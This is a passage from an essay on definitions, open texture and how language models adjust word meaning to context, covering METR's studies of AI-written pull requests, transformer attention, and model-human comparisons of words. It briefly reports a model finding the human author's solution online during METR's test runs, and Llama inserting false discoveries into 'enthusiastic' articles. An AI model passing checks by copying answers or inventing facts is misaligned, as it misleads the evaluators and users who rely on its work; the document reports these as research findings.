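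The standard also measures only part of what people ordinarily mean by "clean". ISO classifies air by particles from 0.1 to 5 micrometres. At designated places in the room, an instrument detects these particles by the light they scatter, and it counts a bacterium and a speck of dust alike. A dried coffee stain on the floor doesn't affect the count unless it sheds particles, so mopping it up can make the room cleaner without changing its class.

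Even the measurement depends on choices about sampling and occupancy. The sampling plan gives at least 95 per cent confidence that 90 per cent of the area meets the limits, so part of a passing room may exceed them. Anyone stating the class must also give the occupancy state, because people shed particles. A room may reach class 5 when nobody is in it but only class 7 during a shift. An order to "keep the room at class 5" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the occupancy state.

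### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Automated tests can check whether the change does what it should. Defining "finished" as "all the tests pass" is attractive because the result doesn't depend on who runs the tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared this definition with human judgement. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the human authors' tests 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

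Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one did not properly implement the main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The sample is very small, and the reviewers were METR's own researchers, not the projects' maintainers.

METR dealt with both limitations in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming tasks, and all but 31 of the pull requests had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged,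 and METR did not tell them which changes were written by humans and which by AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, so their standard was laxer than usual in that respect.

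The 68 per cent figure means that these maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their projects had once accepted. So if "finished" means 'fit to merge', what counts as finished depends on who is reviewing. The set-up may explain part of this, because the problems were old and the reviewers could not run the projects' usual checks. They also rated the average human change as about 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so they were mostly objecting to details, but details are what people argue about when they disagree over whether a job is finished.

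Tests can be too strict as well as too lax. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works. METR found that this had happened on one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests.

These models are no longer current; the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in September 2025. They also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that AI cannot write mergeable code. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports on a later benchmark, FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored best on FrontierCode's hardest tasks, with 13.4 per cent of its changes judged mergeable, though stronger models have appeared since. The figure is not comparable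 with METR's because Cognition picked those tasks for their difficulty.

### The regress of definitions

The trouble with "commonly employed" suggests a general argument against relying on definitions:

1. The extension of a word can vary with the occasion.
2. A definition explains the word by means of other words.
3. The extensions of those words can vary too.
4. So the definition fixes the first word's extension only if something fixes theirs.
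5. If that something is another definition, the same problem arises again.

The definition of an empty drum has already been reworded or explained several times. It first relied on the phrase "commonly employed". California replaced that phrase with "practicable", which it then explained using the phrase "a continuous stream". An inspector could still wonder whether a quick run of drops counts as a stream.

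The third premise is the sceptic's claim about practically all words, but a weak version of it is enough for the argument. Even "2.5 centimetres" leaves room for doubt. If the resin has set at a slope, one inspector may measure the deepest point and another the average depth.

The argument shows only that definitions are never complete, and an incomplete definition can still help a great deal. If each round of definition settled nine in ten of the cases the previous round left open, then of 1,000 doubtful drums, 100 would remain after one round, ten after two and one after three. These numbers are invented, and the improvement depends on explaining each word by clearer ones. For example, "no deeper than 2.5 centimetres" is clearer than "empty", but "of acceptable quality" is no clearer than "finished".

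The regress also tends to end without a further definition. The Californian inspector turns the drum over and watches, and may have learned from a colleague what counts as a stream. Wittgenstein argued that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, since otherwise every interpretation would need another. On this view, a definition works because its readers share a good deal of training, and it is likely to fail with readers who lack that training. It also relies on unwritten assumptions, as Searle argued about orders in general.

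### Cases nobody foresaw

In his 1945 essay "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave another reason why definitions are incomplete. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition of gold does not settle whether this substance is gold, because nobody had thought of the possibility. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*, and thought that most words for things in the world have it, though mathematical terms do not.

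A word has open texture if borderline cases could still turn up, even if it has none now. This differs from vagueness, which can be reduced by a more exact rule. For example, "over 1.85 metres" can remove most of the borderline cases of "tall". But no rule can prevent new kinds of borderline cases from turning up, because nobody can list everything that might happen.

In 2025, METR tested a model on programming tasks from public projects, and in several runs the model found the human author's solution online. Code copied from that solution would pass every test and so meet the definition of finished, but it wouldn't show whether the model could do the task. METR excluded those runs from the results.

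In that example the definition gave an answer, but the wrong one for METR's purpose. Something similar happened with the rule on acutely hazardous waste, which once required hospitals to rinse certain drug containers three times before they counted as empty. In 2019 EPA introduced separate definitions, which appear in *Residues of hazardous waste pharmaceuticals in empty containers* in the eCFR. A syringe is now empty when someone has fully depressed the plunger, and an intravenous bag is empty if the patient has received all of the drug. Triple rinsing such containers is "no longer required or allowed", according to Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental agency. So a definition can need repair even when it has no gap of the kind that interested Waismann.

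One can reply that a definition needs to settle only the cases that will actually arise. Wittgenstein says that an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding one can imagine. A jeweller can sell gold rings without deciding whether Waismann's substance is gold. This is a good reply for most instructions. A family that tells an assistant to "empty the fridge, which means everything except jars" has probably covered every case that will come up that summer.

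The strength of the reply depends on how often people will use the definition. If a strange case comes up once in a million uses, a family that empties its fridge twice a year will meet one every 500,000 years on average. American facilities, which clean 40 million drums a year, will meet about 40 a year. A standing instruction to widely used software is closer to the rule for drums, because the software will also apply it many times.

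The definition can also change which cases arise. Before the one-inch limit, nobody had a reason to leave exactly an inch in a drum. People who profit from a gap in a definition will look for it, so its writer cannot estimate future cases just by counting past ones.

### Definitions, examples, measurements and purposes

A speaker can add other things to an order besides a definition. Suppose a manager tells a worker to empty some petrol drums, which a welder is going to cut open.

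| What the manager adds | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: "Empty means that nothing more will pour or pump out" | The worker can apply it to any drum of liquid | It allows a film that gives off explosive vapour |
| Measurement: "Less than 2.5 centimetres left" | Two people with a ruler will usually agree | It allows several litres |
| Examples: "This one is empty and that one isn't" | The worker sees what no description mentions | The worker may notice the wrong difference, such as the size of the drums |
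| Purpose: "A welder is going to cut them open" | The worker can deal with cases the manager forgot | A worker who knows nothing about vapour learns little from it |

Measurements are best when many people have to reach the same verdict and can measure the quantity that matters. For petrol drums, a gas detector would be better than a ruler, but the manager has to know about vapour to choose it.

Examples are most useful near the boundary. A worker who is shown a full drum and a spotless one learns nothing about the film, but a worker who is shown two drained drums, only one of which has had its vapour removed, learns exactly where the line is. Examples may also convey standards that are tedious to write down. METR suggested in 2025 that project-specific instructions with good examples might bring AI code closer to what maintainers accept, though it did not test this. Writing the standards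 down instead can take a long time. Hyrax reports that for FrontierCode, each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task turning their judgement into written criteria.

Of the additions in the table, only a stated purpose helps with cases nobody has thought of, so it is the natural answer to open texture. It does not replace the others, because it leaves more to each hearer's judgement. People who have to agree without talking, like Hannikainen's paired players, would have reason to prefer the ruler.

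A manager can give both a purpose and a measurement, but the two may conflict. A drum with two centimetres of petrol left in it would meet the limit and could kill the welder. A worker who knew only the limit would hand the drum over, but knowing that it was going to a welder would give them a reason to stop and ask.

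## How language models adjust a word to its context

Suppose a language model that controls warehouse robots receives the order about the petrol drums: "A welder is going to cut these drums open, so make sure they are empty." The model represents "empty" by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the earlier word "welder" changes those numbers. The resulting vector, which represents the word as it occurs in this sentence, is called a contextual embedding. It takes separate evidence to show that the change in the numbers also changes which drums the robots treat as empty.

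### From a fixed vector to a contextual one

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. The description in Grindrod's *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) comes down to these steps:

1. *Look-up.* The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table supplies a starting vector for each token, which is the same in every text.
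2. *Position.* Many models add a second vector for the token's place in the text. Without it, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, the input would carry no information about word order.
3. *Attention.* Units called attention heads mix information from other tokens into each token's vector.
4. *Further processing.* The model combines the results from all the heads and passes them through another small network.
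5. *Repetition.* The next layer does the same with the new vectors.

A model with 24 layers therefore goes through 25 sets of vectors, counting the first, as *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) points out.

Attention is the step that brings in the context. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, whose numbers come from training, to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight of token *j* in the new vector for token *i* is:

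aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

newᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the products. *d* is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by the sum over all tokens *m* makes the weights add up to 1. The formula for all the tokens at once is usually written as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

In a small example, each vector has two entries, one for hygiene and one for the law. "Clean" starts at (1, 1), "glassware" at (3, 0) and "record", as in "criminal record", at (0, 3). To keep the arithmetic short, the example sets each token's query, key and value equal to its starting vector and ignores the other words.

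In "Check that the glassware is clean", the score of "glassware" for "clean" is (1 × 3 + 1 × 0) / √2, or about 2.12. The score of "clean" for itself is (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √2, or about 1.41. The exponentials of these scores are 8.34 and 4.11, so the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The new vector for "clean" is 0.67 × (3, 0) + 0.33 × (1, 1) = (2.34, 0.33). In "Check that the criminal record is clean", the same calculation gives "clean" the vector (0.33, 2.34).

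Researchers usually compare two such vectors by their cosine distance, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The two vectors for "clean" started at a distance of 0 and are now 0.72 apart.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the entries have no labels such as "hygiene". Real models also have many more heads. GPT-3, for example, has 96 in each of its 96 layers. With several layers, one word can affect another through a third. In "Check that the laboratory glassware is clean", the first layer mixes something from "laboratory" into the vector for "glassware", and the second layer mixes that vector into the one for "clean".

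Word order also matters. Some models, such as Google's BERT, use the words on both sides of a token, but most chatbots use only those before it. If the manager says "Make sure the drums are empty, because a welder is going to cut them open", such a chatbot's vector for "empty" contains nothing about the welder. But the vectors for later tokens can draw on both words, so the model can also adjust a word's meaning outside that word's own contextual embedding.

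### Where to look for an extension

The model uses its final vectors to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Nothing in this process, including the vector (2.34, 0.33), lists the things that "clean" applies to, and a vector with thousands of entries wouldn't either. One therefore has to judge what a model counts as clean by what it writes or does, for instance by describing a hundred jars and asking which are clean, or by telling it to wash the dirty ones.

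Asking a model what a word covers and observing how it acts on the word can give different results. A coding model might answer that a file containing a single space is not empty, then delete that file when a user tells it to remove the empty ones. The model may have adjusted "empty" differently because the question and the instruction are different contexts, or it may just be inconsistent.

The vectors alone don't show whether a word's meaning has narrowed or broadened, because they also change for reasons unrelated to what the word covers. Grindrod observes that the vectors for "Birds fly" will differ depending on whether a sentence about London comes first, although that sentence doesn't change which birds the word "birds" covers.

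### Do the distances match people's judgments?

Older systems such as Word2vec, from 2013, gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a river bank or a savings bank. BERT was one of the first widely used models to produce a new vector for each use of a word, and researchers soon compared the distances between these vectors with human judgments.

In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) asked about a hundred students to arrange the dictionary senses of words on a screen, with related senses close together. The experiment covered 32 words. For each sense, the researchers averaged BERT's vectors over sentences that used the word in that sense. The distances between these averages correlated with the students' distances at 0.57, compared with 0.06 for random arrangements. In both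 BERT's vectors and the students' arrangements, unrelated meanings, such as the two kinds of bat, were further apart than related ones, such as chicken the animal and chicken the meat.

This was good evidence that BERT's vectors reflect differences between conventional senses. It provides little evidence about modulation, because averaging over all the uses of a sense removes the differences between individual uses. For example, if the dictionary lists 'washed' and 'sterilised' under one sense of "clean", the average combines sentences where the word means 'washed' with sentences where it means 'sterilised'.

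Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared individual sentences instead. They used human ratings, published in 2021, of how related a word's meanings are in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They tested models from the Pythia series, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Distances in the smallest model explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explained 60 per cent, close to the 64 per cent that represented agreement among people. A model with 410 million parameters reached 52 per cent.

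They also looked for the heads responsible. In the smallest model, one head gave clues such as "marinated" an average weight of 0.76 when it updated words such as "lamb", far more than the model's heads typically did. But when the researchers changed the wording to "friendly sort of lamb", that head put most of its weight on "of", because it largely attended to whichever word came just before the noun. Another head in the same layer still gave weight to "friendly". In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads still gave weight to the clue despite the extra words, and some also did so when the clue was a verb, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case".

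The smallest model lost about a fifth more of its performance with the two heads disabled than with two others in the same layer disabled. Disabling six heads in the larger model had almost no effect. This may be because its 384 heads overlap in what they do, so looking for one head that handles ambiguity would be a mistake.

### Similar vectors, different predictions

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that a model can treat two uses of a word differently without keeping their vectors apart, so distance is not always a reliable guide to meaning. For words such as "bear" and "mouse", they measured the distance between the word's vectors in two sentences at each layer of three models. They also inserted the vector from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most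 likely next tokens then matched those for the first sentence. These are the results for words with unrelated meanings, with swaps in one direction (the other direction gave similar figures).

| Model | Distance in early, middle and late layers | Matching tokens after a swap in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
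| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the models' predictions for the two sentences kept diverging until the last layer. Scott and colleagues offer this as an explanation for a puzzling result from Capone and others in 2024. When chatbots rated how similar two uses of a word were, their ratings agreed moderately well with people's ratings but only weakly with the distances between the chatbots' own vectors.

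The last layer's vector for a token determines which token the model predicts next, so a swap just before the end is almost certain to change the prediction too. Late swaps are therefore less informative than swaps in the middle layers, after which the model still has many layers in which it could undo the swap.

Some of the sentences also clarify a word's meaning only after the word appears, which is a problem because all three models use only earlier words. One pair compares "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money." At "bank" in the first sentence, the models have only "The" to use as context, so the distance can reflect only the difference between the words before "bank", not the difference between a river bank and a savings bank. To check that changes of position do not explain the distances, Scott and colleagues compared "The cat chased the mouse"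 with "The mouse chased the cat", but those two sentences share all their words. A better check would compare two differently worded sentences that use a word in the same sense. The ratings that Rivière and Trott used include such pairs.

### "Artificial intelligence" and other combinations

An adjective can change what its noun applies to without choosing between two dictionary senses, so adjective-noun pairs are closer to modulation than "bank" is. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) tested several open models with questions such as "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?" People's answers to that question depend on the situation. A group of paid actors may count as a crowd, but a group of painted dummies is less likely to.

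Each of 28 such pairs came with short descriptions of two situations, one that favoured "yes" and one that favoured "no". The best models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, chose the intended answer about as often as people did. This held for common combinations and also for ones that never occur in a large collection of web text, for which the models could not simply have remembered the answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can adjust what a noun covers to suit the context, though it comes from a small set of examples.

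People often disagree when they are given no description, so the researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with that of people's answers over 798 pairs. The best models matched the human spread for at most 75 per cent of the pairs. They did worst on pairs that divide people and on unusual cases such as "homemade cat". A homemade thing is usually still an example of the noun, but a homemade cat need not be a cat. When asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, most models answered "definitely yes", while people tended to choose "probably yes".

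A model's vectors may contain information that its answers do not reflect. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, gave twelve models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three kinds of task:

- A runner who sets a new record has set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief may not be the arrest of a thief.
- A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
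- A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

Scores varied widely, even within one family of models. On the first task, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. On the second, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question if half the correct answers were "yes". Yet for the first two tasks, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors predicted the correct answers better than chance. Dhar and colleagues accept that this does not show that the models use the information. The classifier learned from the correct answers and may have found a pattern that does not affect what the model writes.

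### Figurative uses

In "This food is gas", "gas" is young people's slang for "very good". *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models understand sentences like this, along with idioms, jokes, sarcasm and plain statements. More than 200 students and four models rated 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is this sarcastic?"

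GPT-4's average ratings were the closest to the students', with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the kind of sentence. In a second comparison, based on which sentences received similar ratings across all 40 questions, GPT-4's correlations with people were about 0.5 to 0.85. Those of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B were mostly between 0.1 and 0.35, and near zero for sarcasm. Idioms and slang were harder than plain statements.

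Bollepally and colleagues describe the second measure as a comparison of representations, but they calculated it from the ratings, not from vectors inside the models. It is therefore evidence about the models' answers, and it shows that two sets of ratings can agree on average and still group the sentences differently. The sentences also include whole idioms and jokes, so the results are only partly about single words.

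Larger models do not come closer to people on every measure. Bollepally and colleagues found that size made little difference to the pattern of ratings in three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared ratings on ten aspects of meaning and found that larger models were closer to people overall, but not on every aspect. Size accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation. All the models in these studies are well behind the newest ones, whose makers seldom let outsiders inspect the models' vectors.

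### The case for a stored meaning

The starting vector looks much like an encoded meaning, because it belongs to the word and is the same every time the word is used, before the context adjusts it. But it could have been just a placeholder that identified the word, with all the information about meaning stored in the later layers.

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT. They used a standard algorithm to sort the starting vectors of all 50,265 of its tokens into 200 clusters. Many clusters held only symbols and pieces of words, but 67 clearly grouped words by meaning. The words nearest the centre of one were "vehicle", "laptop", "device", "car" and "smartphone". The researchers also compared the clusters with people's ratings of words on attributes such as how pleasant or concrete they are. They found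 that 73 clusters differed from the vocabulary as a whole on at least one of five such attributes by more than chance would explain.

The starting vectors therefore carry information about word meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models still require a store of word meanings, but their results show only that RoBERTa has such a store, not that it needs one. To test whether a model needs one, researchers could give every token an arbitrary vector, keep those vectors fixed and train the rest of the model around them. If this model did as well as one with learned starting vectors, the later layers could supply the meanings by themselves.

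The vectors are also quite different from encoded meanings such as 'uncooked' for "raw". Words that occur in similar sentences get similar vectors, even when they never apply to the same things. One cluster contains both "sadness" and "excitement", and another mixes colours with flavours. The English word "rock" has two unrelated meanings, but BERT has one starting vector for it, whose nearest neighbours include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk".

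Another difference is that Recanati allows a word's meaning to stay unchanged in literal use. Grindrod points out that this practically never happens in a transformer, because every word's vector changes as it passes through the layers. The vector changes whether or not its starting value requires it, so Grindrod classes the process as modulation rather than saturation. But the same steps apply to "I", whose reference depends on the speaker, to "bank", which requires a choice between meanings, and to "empty", which a hearer could take strictly. The transformer's design doesn't include philosophers' distinctions between these cases, although a model might learn something like them.

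### The case for past uses

A language model's training seems to fit meaning eliminativism, the view that speakers store only past uses of a word. The model predicts missing or upcoming tokens in an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the starting vectors and the model's other parameters to reduce the errors. Nobody gives the model a definition of "clean", so, like Recanati's learner Tom, it has to learn the word from other people's uses of it.

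Grindrod rejects the comparison because the starting vectors and the contextual embeddings are the same kind of object, lists of the same length shaped by training. Anyone who denies that the starting vectors are meanings because they only summarize past use would have to say the same about the contextual embeddings, and the model would then not have interpreted the sentence at all. This is a fair reply to anyone who grants that the model interprets sentences, as Grindrod assumes for the sake of argument. An eliminativist could answer that speakers also have summaries of past uses in place of meanings, and then the two sides would disagree mostly about what to call these summaries.

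Tom and a trained model differ more clearly in how they store past uses of a word. Tom remembers separate situations. The model can repeat some passages from its training, but it has no list of sentences containing "clean" to search through. It stores past uses mainly as adjustments to numbers that it also uses for other words.

To test whether comparison with known cases would be enough to explain a model's answers, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, built a program that works purely by analogy. To decide whether a counterfeit scarf is a scarf, it finds similar pairs for which it has people's answers, such as "counterfeit watch", and copies those answers. They tested it on combinations that were absent from their collection of web text, such as "fake reef", and measured how far its spread of answers was from people's, on a scale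 from 0 (identical) to 1. The program's best result was 0.25, and Llama 3 70B's was 0.17. The program and Llama also tended to go wrong on different pairs.

Ross and colleagues conclude that Llama, like people, probably combines the meanings of the two words. That may be right, but their program had answers for only 279 pairs, while Llama was trained on far more text. An eliminativist could say the program did worse because it had too few past cases. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully distinguish this explanation from a fault in analogy itself.

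The mechanism also resembles a third view, holism, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vectors as positions in a network of similarities, and the layers as refining those positions to fit the text. This description is compatible with either of the other comparisons, since a position could count as a stored meaning or as a summary of past uses.

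### From models to people

Grindrod thinks that language models can show how communication *could* work. Cappelen and Lepore have argued that people could not communicate if context affected meaning as thoroughly as radical contextualists claim. A transformer lets the context change every word's vector without a fixed limit and still gives useful answers, which counts against that argument but doesn't show that people understand words in the same way.

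There are good reasons to doubt that language models adjust words to context the way people do. A child learns to talk from far less language than a chatbot's training text contains, and sees the cups and shoes that people are talking about. People also process unrelated meanings differently from related ones, whereas the three models that Scott and colleagues studied processed "bank", whose meanings are unrelated, much like "mouse", whose meanings are related, from layer to layer. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) warns that theories in Grice's tradition make assumptions about human speakers that may not suit a system that predicts text, so a model's success at a task need not mean that it follows the steps such a theory describes. Gvoždiak considers probabilistic accounts a better fit, but an account such as Lassiter and Goodman's can describe a good interpretation without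 explaining how anyone reaches it.

Even transformers with the same basic design can respond differently when a layer is disabled. Scott and colleagues set the vectors in one layer at a time to zero and measured the effect on later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all the distance between a word's two uses. In Llama, zeroing a layer never removed more than about 15 per cent of the distance, but it nearly eliminated the difference between the predictions. Yet all three models had shown the same rise and fall in distance. If such similar models depend on their layers in such different ways, similar answers from a model and a person are weak evidence that both used the same process.

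## Where models draw the line, compared with people

Someone who asks a chatbot for an "enthusiastic" article about a space telescope wants an energetic tone, not invented discoveries. Researchers test whether models respect such distinctions by comparing what a model writes or does with what people expect or with people's own answers.

### What "enthusiastic" does to an article

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, study a word's *operational semantics*, the change that the word makes to a model's output when someone adds it to a prompt. They wanted to find words whose effects would surprise the people who use them. Reading the output for every word would take too long, so they used the model's own calculations to pick out suspicious pairs of words:

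1. Give the model a prompt that contains the word *w*, such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats", and keep its answer, *o*.
2. Take the generic prompt *x*, "write an article about cats", and calculate how its vector would have to change to make *o* more likely.
3. Average the result over 100 prompts, to get one vector for *w*.
4. Compare the vectors for two words. If they point in nearly the same direction, the two words have similar effects on the model.

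The formula for the second step is:

v(w) = ∇ₑ log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the probability of the enthusiastic article when the model is given only the generic prompt, and e is the vector for the first token of the user's message. The gradient ∇ₑ gives the rate at which the log of that probability rises as each entry of e increases. So v(w) is roughly the change to e that would make the generic prompt work like the enthusiastic one.

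Suppose the vector for "witty" is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "insulting" is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. For their two models, Jones and colleagues counted words as similar above 0.93 (Mistral 7B) and above 0.98 (Llama 3 8B), so this pair would count as similar for Mistral but not for Llama.

Three annotators then judged, for each pair of qualities, whether they would expect a request for one to produce more of the other. The researchers used only the pairs on which all three agreed. A model could clash with the annotators by producing something none of them expected, such as insults when asked for wit, or by failing to produce something they all expected, such as more detail when asked to be thorough.

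Finally, the researchers sampled some of the clashes and tested each on 100 prompts. GPT-4 compared the text written with the word to the text written without it. These are some of the results for writing tasks:

| Model | Word in the prompt | Effect on the text | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "enthusiastic" | More dishonest | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | "humorous" | More inaccurate | 100% |
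| Mistral 7B | "witty" | More disrespectful | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | "quirky" | More insulting | 97% |

In one enthusiastic article, Llama presented water vapour in Mars's atmosphere as a mind-boggling new finding by the James Webb Space Telescope, though astronomers had known about it since the 1960s.

The 97 per cent figure is the share of prompts for which GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic text *more* dishonest than the plain one, so even a small exaggeration could count. Some such effects are common even among pairs chosen without the model's vectors. When the researchers tested pairs that people simply found unexpected, Llama's text changed in the unexpected direction 48 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80 per cent for the pairs their method picked out. GPT-4's judgements seem reliable, since it agreed with human annotators on 97 per cent of the examples where they were unanimous.

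It doesn't follow that Llama takes "enthusiastic" to cover dishonest articles. A plumber who makes more mistakes when told to work fast has not taken "fast" to mean "careless". Operational semantics includes all of a word's effects, and only some of them reflect what the model takes the word to cover. The comparison with people is also one-sided, because the annotators said what they expected but did not write anything themselves. A copywriter asked for an enthusiastic brochure might well exaggerate too.

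Both models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now. The method could still help by suggesting a safer word. Jones and colleagues propose that a developer who finds this fault could ask for "energetic" articles instead.

### "Slightly" as a number

An agent that controls a budget or a timetable has to turn "slightly" into a number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the instruction "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation", with ten different words in the gap. The model set the percentage of the architects' time in 30 runs for each word.

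"Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" produced 50 per cent in every run. "Moderately" had a lower median, 45 per cent, and Tabach suggests that the model may have read it as an instruction to keep things moderate. The stronger words had medians from 60 to 70 per cent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70. Stronger words mostly got higher numbers, but the ten words gave only five different medians.

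Tabach then told the model how much time the architects already spent on innovation. When that figure was 0 or 5 per cent, the stronger words still raised it about 40 percentage points more than the weaker ones. At 50 per cent, the gap was five points. At 75 per cent, all ten words produced the same median, 80 per cent.

Some of this is sensible. What counts as "slightly more" depends on the starting amount, just as "tall" depends on who is being compared, and a quantity at 75 per cent has little room to rise. Going from 75 to 80 is a reasonable response to an instruction to increase something slightly, but a strange one if the instruction says "drastically", since the quantity could rise by 25 points.

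The model's use of one number for both "slightly" and "somewhat" is harder to compare with human usage, because Tabach tested no people. Tabach ranked the ten words without their input, loosely following a standard grammar of English. Many speakers might also give "slightly" and "marginally" the same number. The study covers only one small model and one task, so it shows that a model can merge words this way but not how common this is.

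### The right average with too little variety

Words for probability allow a better comparison, because psychologists have been asking people to put numbers on them for decades. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested eleven such expressions on 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

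The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people for the expressions in between. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent among the models and 37 per cent among people.

People's numbers for opposites do not add up to 100. Petridis and colleagues measure the shortfall for a word *w* and its opposite *w′* as:

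D = μ(w) + μ(w′) − 100

where μ is the average number given to a word. For "unlikely" and "likely", D was −15 for people and about −4 for the models. So people's two averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. The models are tidier than the speakers whose words they have to interpret, which is not an advantage if a manager says "Tell me about any delivery that is unlikely to arrive on time" and has the usual untidy idea of "unlikely".

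People also disagree about what "possible" means. In the human studies, some put it near zero and others near 50 per cent, so hardly anyone's answer was close to the average of 37. Someone who says "Call me if a leak is possible" could want to hear about every remote risk or only about substantial ones. An assistant that always takes "possible" to mean about 51 per cent will serve only people who mean the latter.

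*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a study based on the party game Wavelength. One player sees a target number on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and another player guesses the number. With "hot" at 0 and "cold" at 100, a player whose target was 70 gave the clue "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. *Table tennis* came out at 45 on the scale from "sport" to "game". The study covers 100 such problems, with 40 human guesses for each, from experiments with 708 people.

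The game suits the study of modulation because players have to stretch words on the spot, such as using "Einstein" as a clue for "deep thought". The best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But people's guesses varied more than the models'. Adding an explicit form of the probabilistic reasoning that Lassiter and Goodman apply to "tall" helped the models choose clues but did not significantly improve their guesses.

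In September 2026, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco published *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, which compares how models and people interpret "reasonable", a common word in contracts and orders. They put 25 questions to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each, and to 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal one. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs and how many minutes a traffic stop should take.

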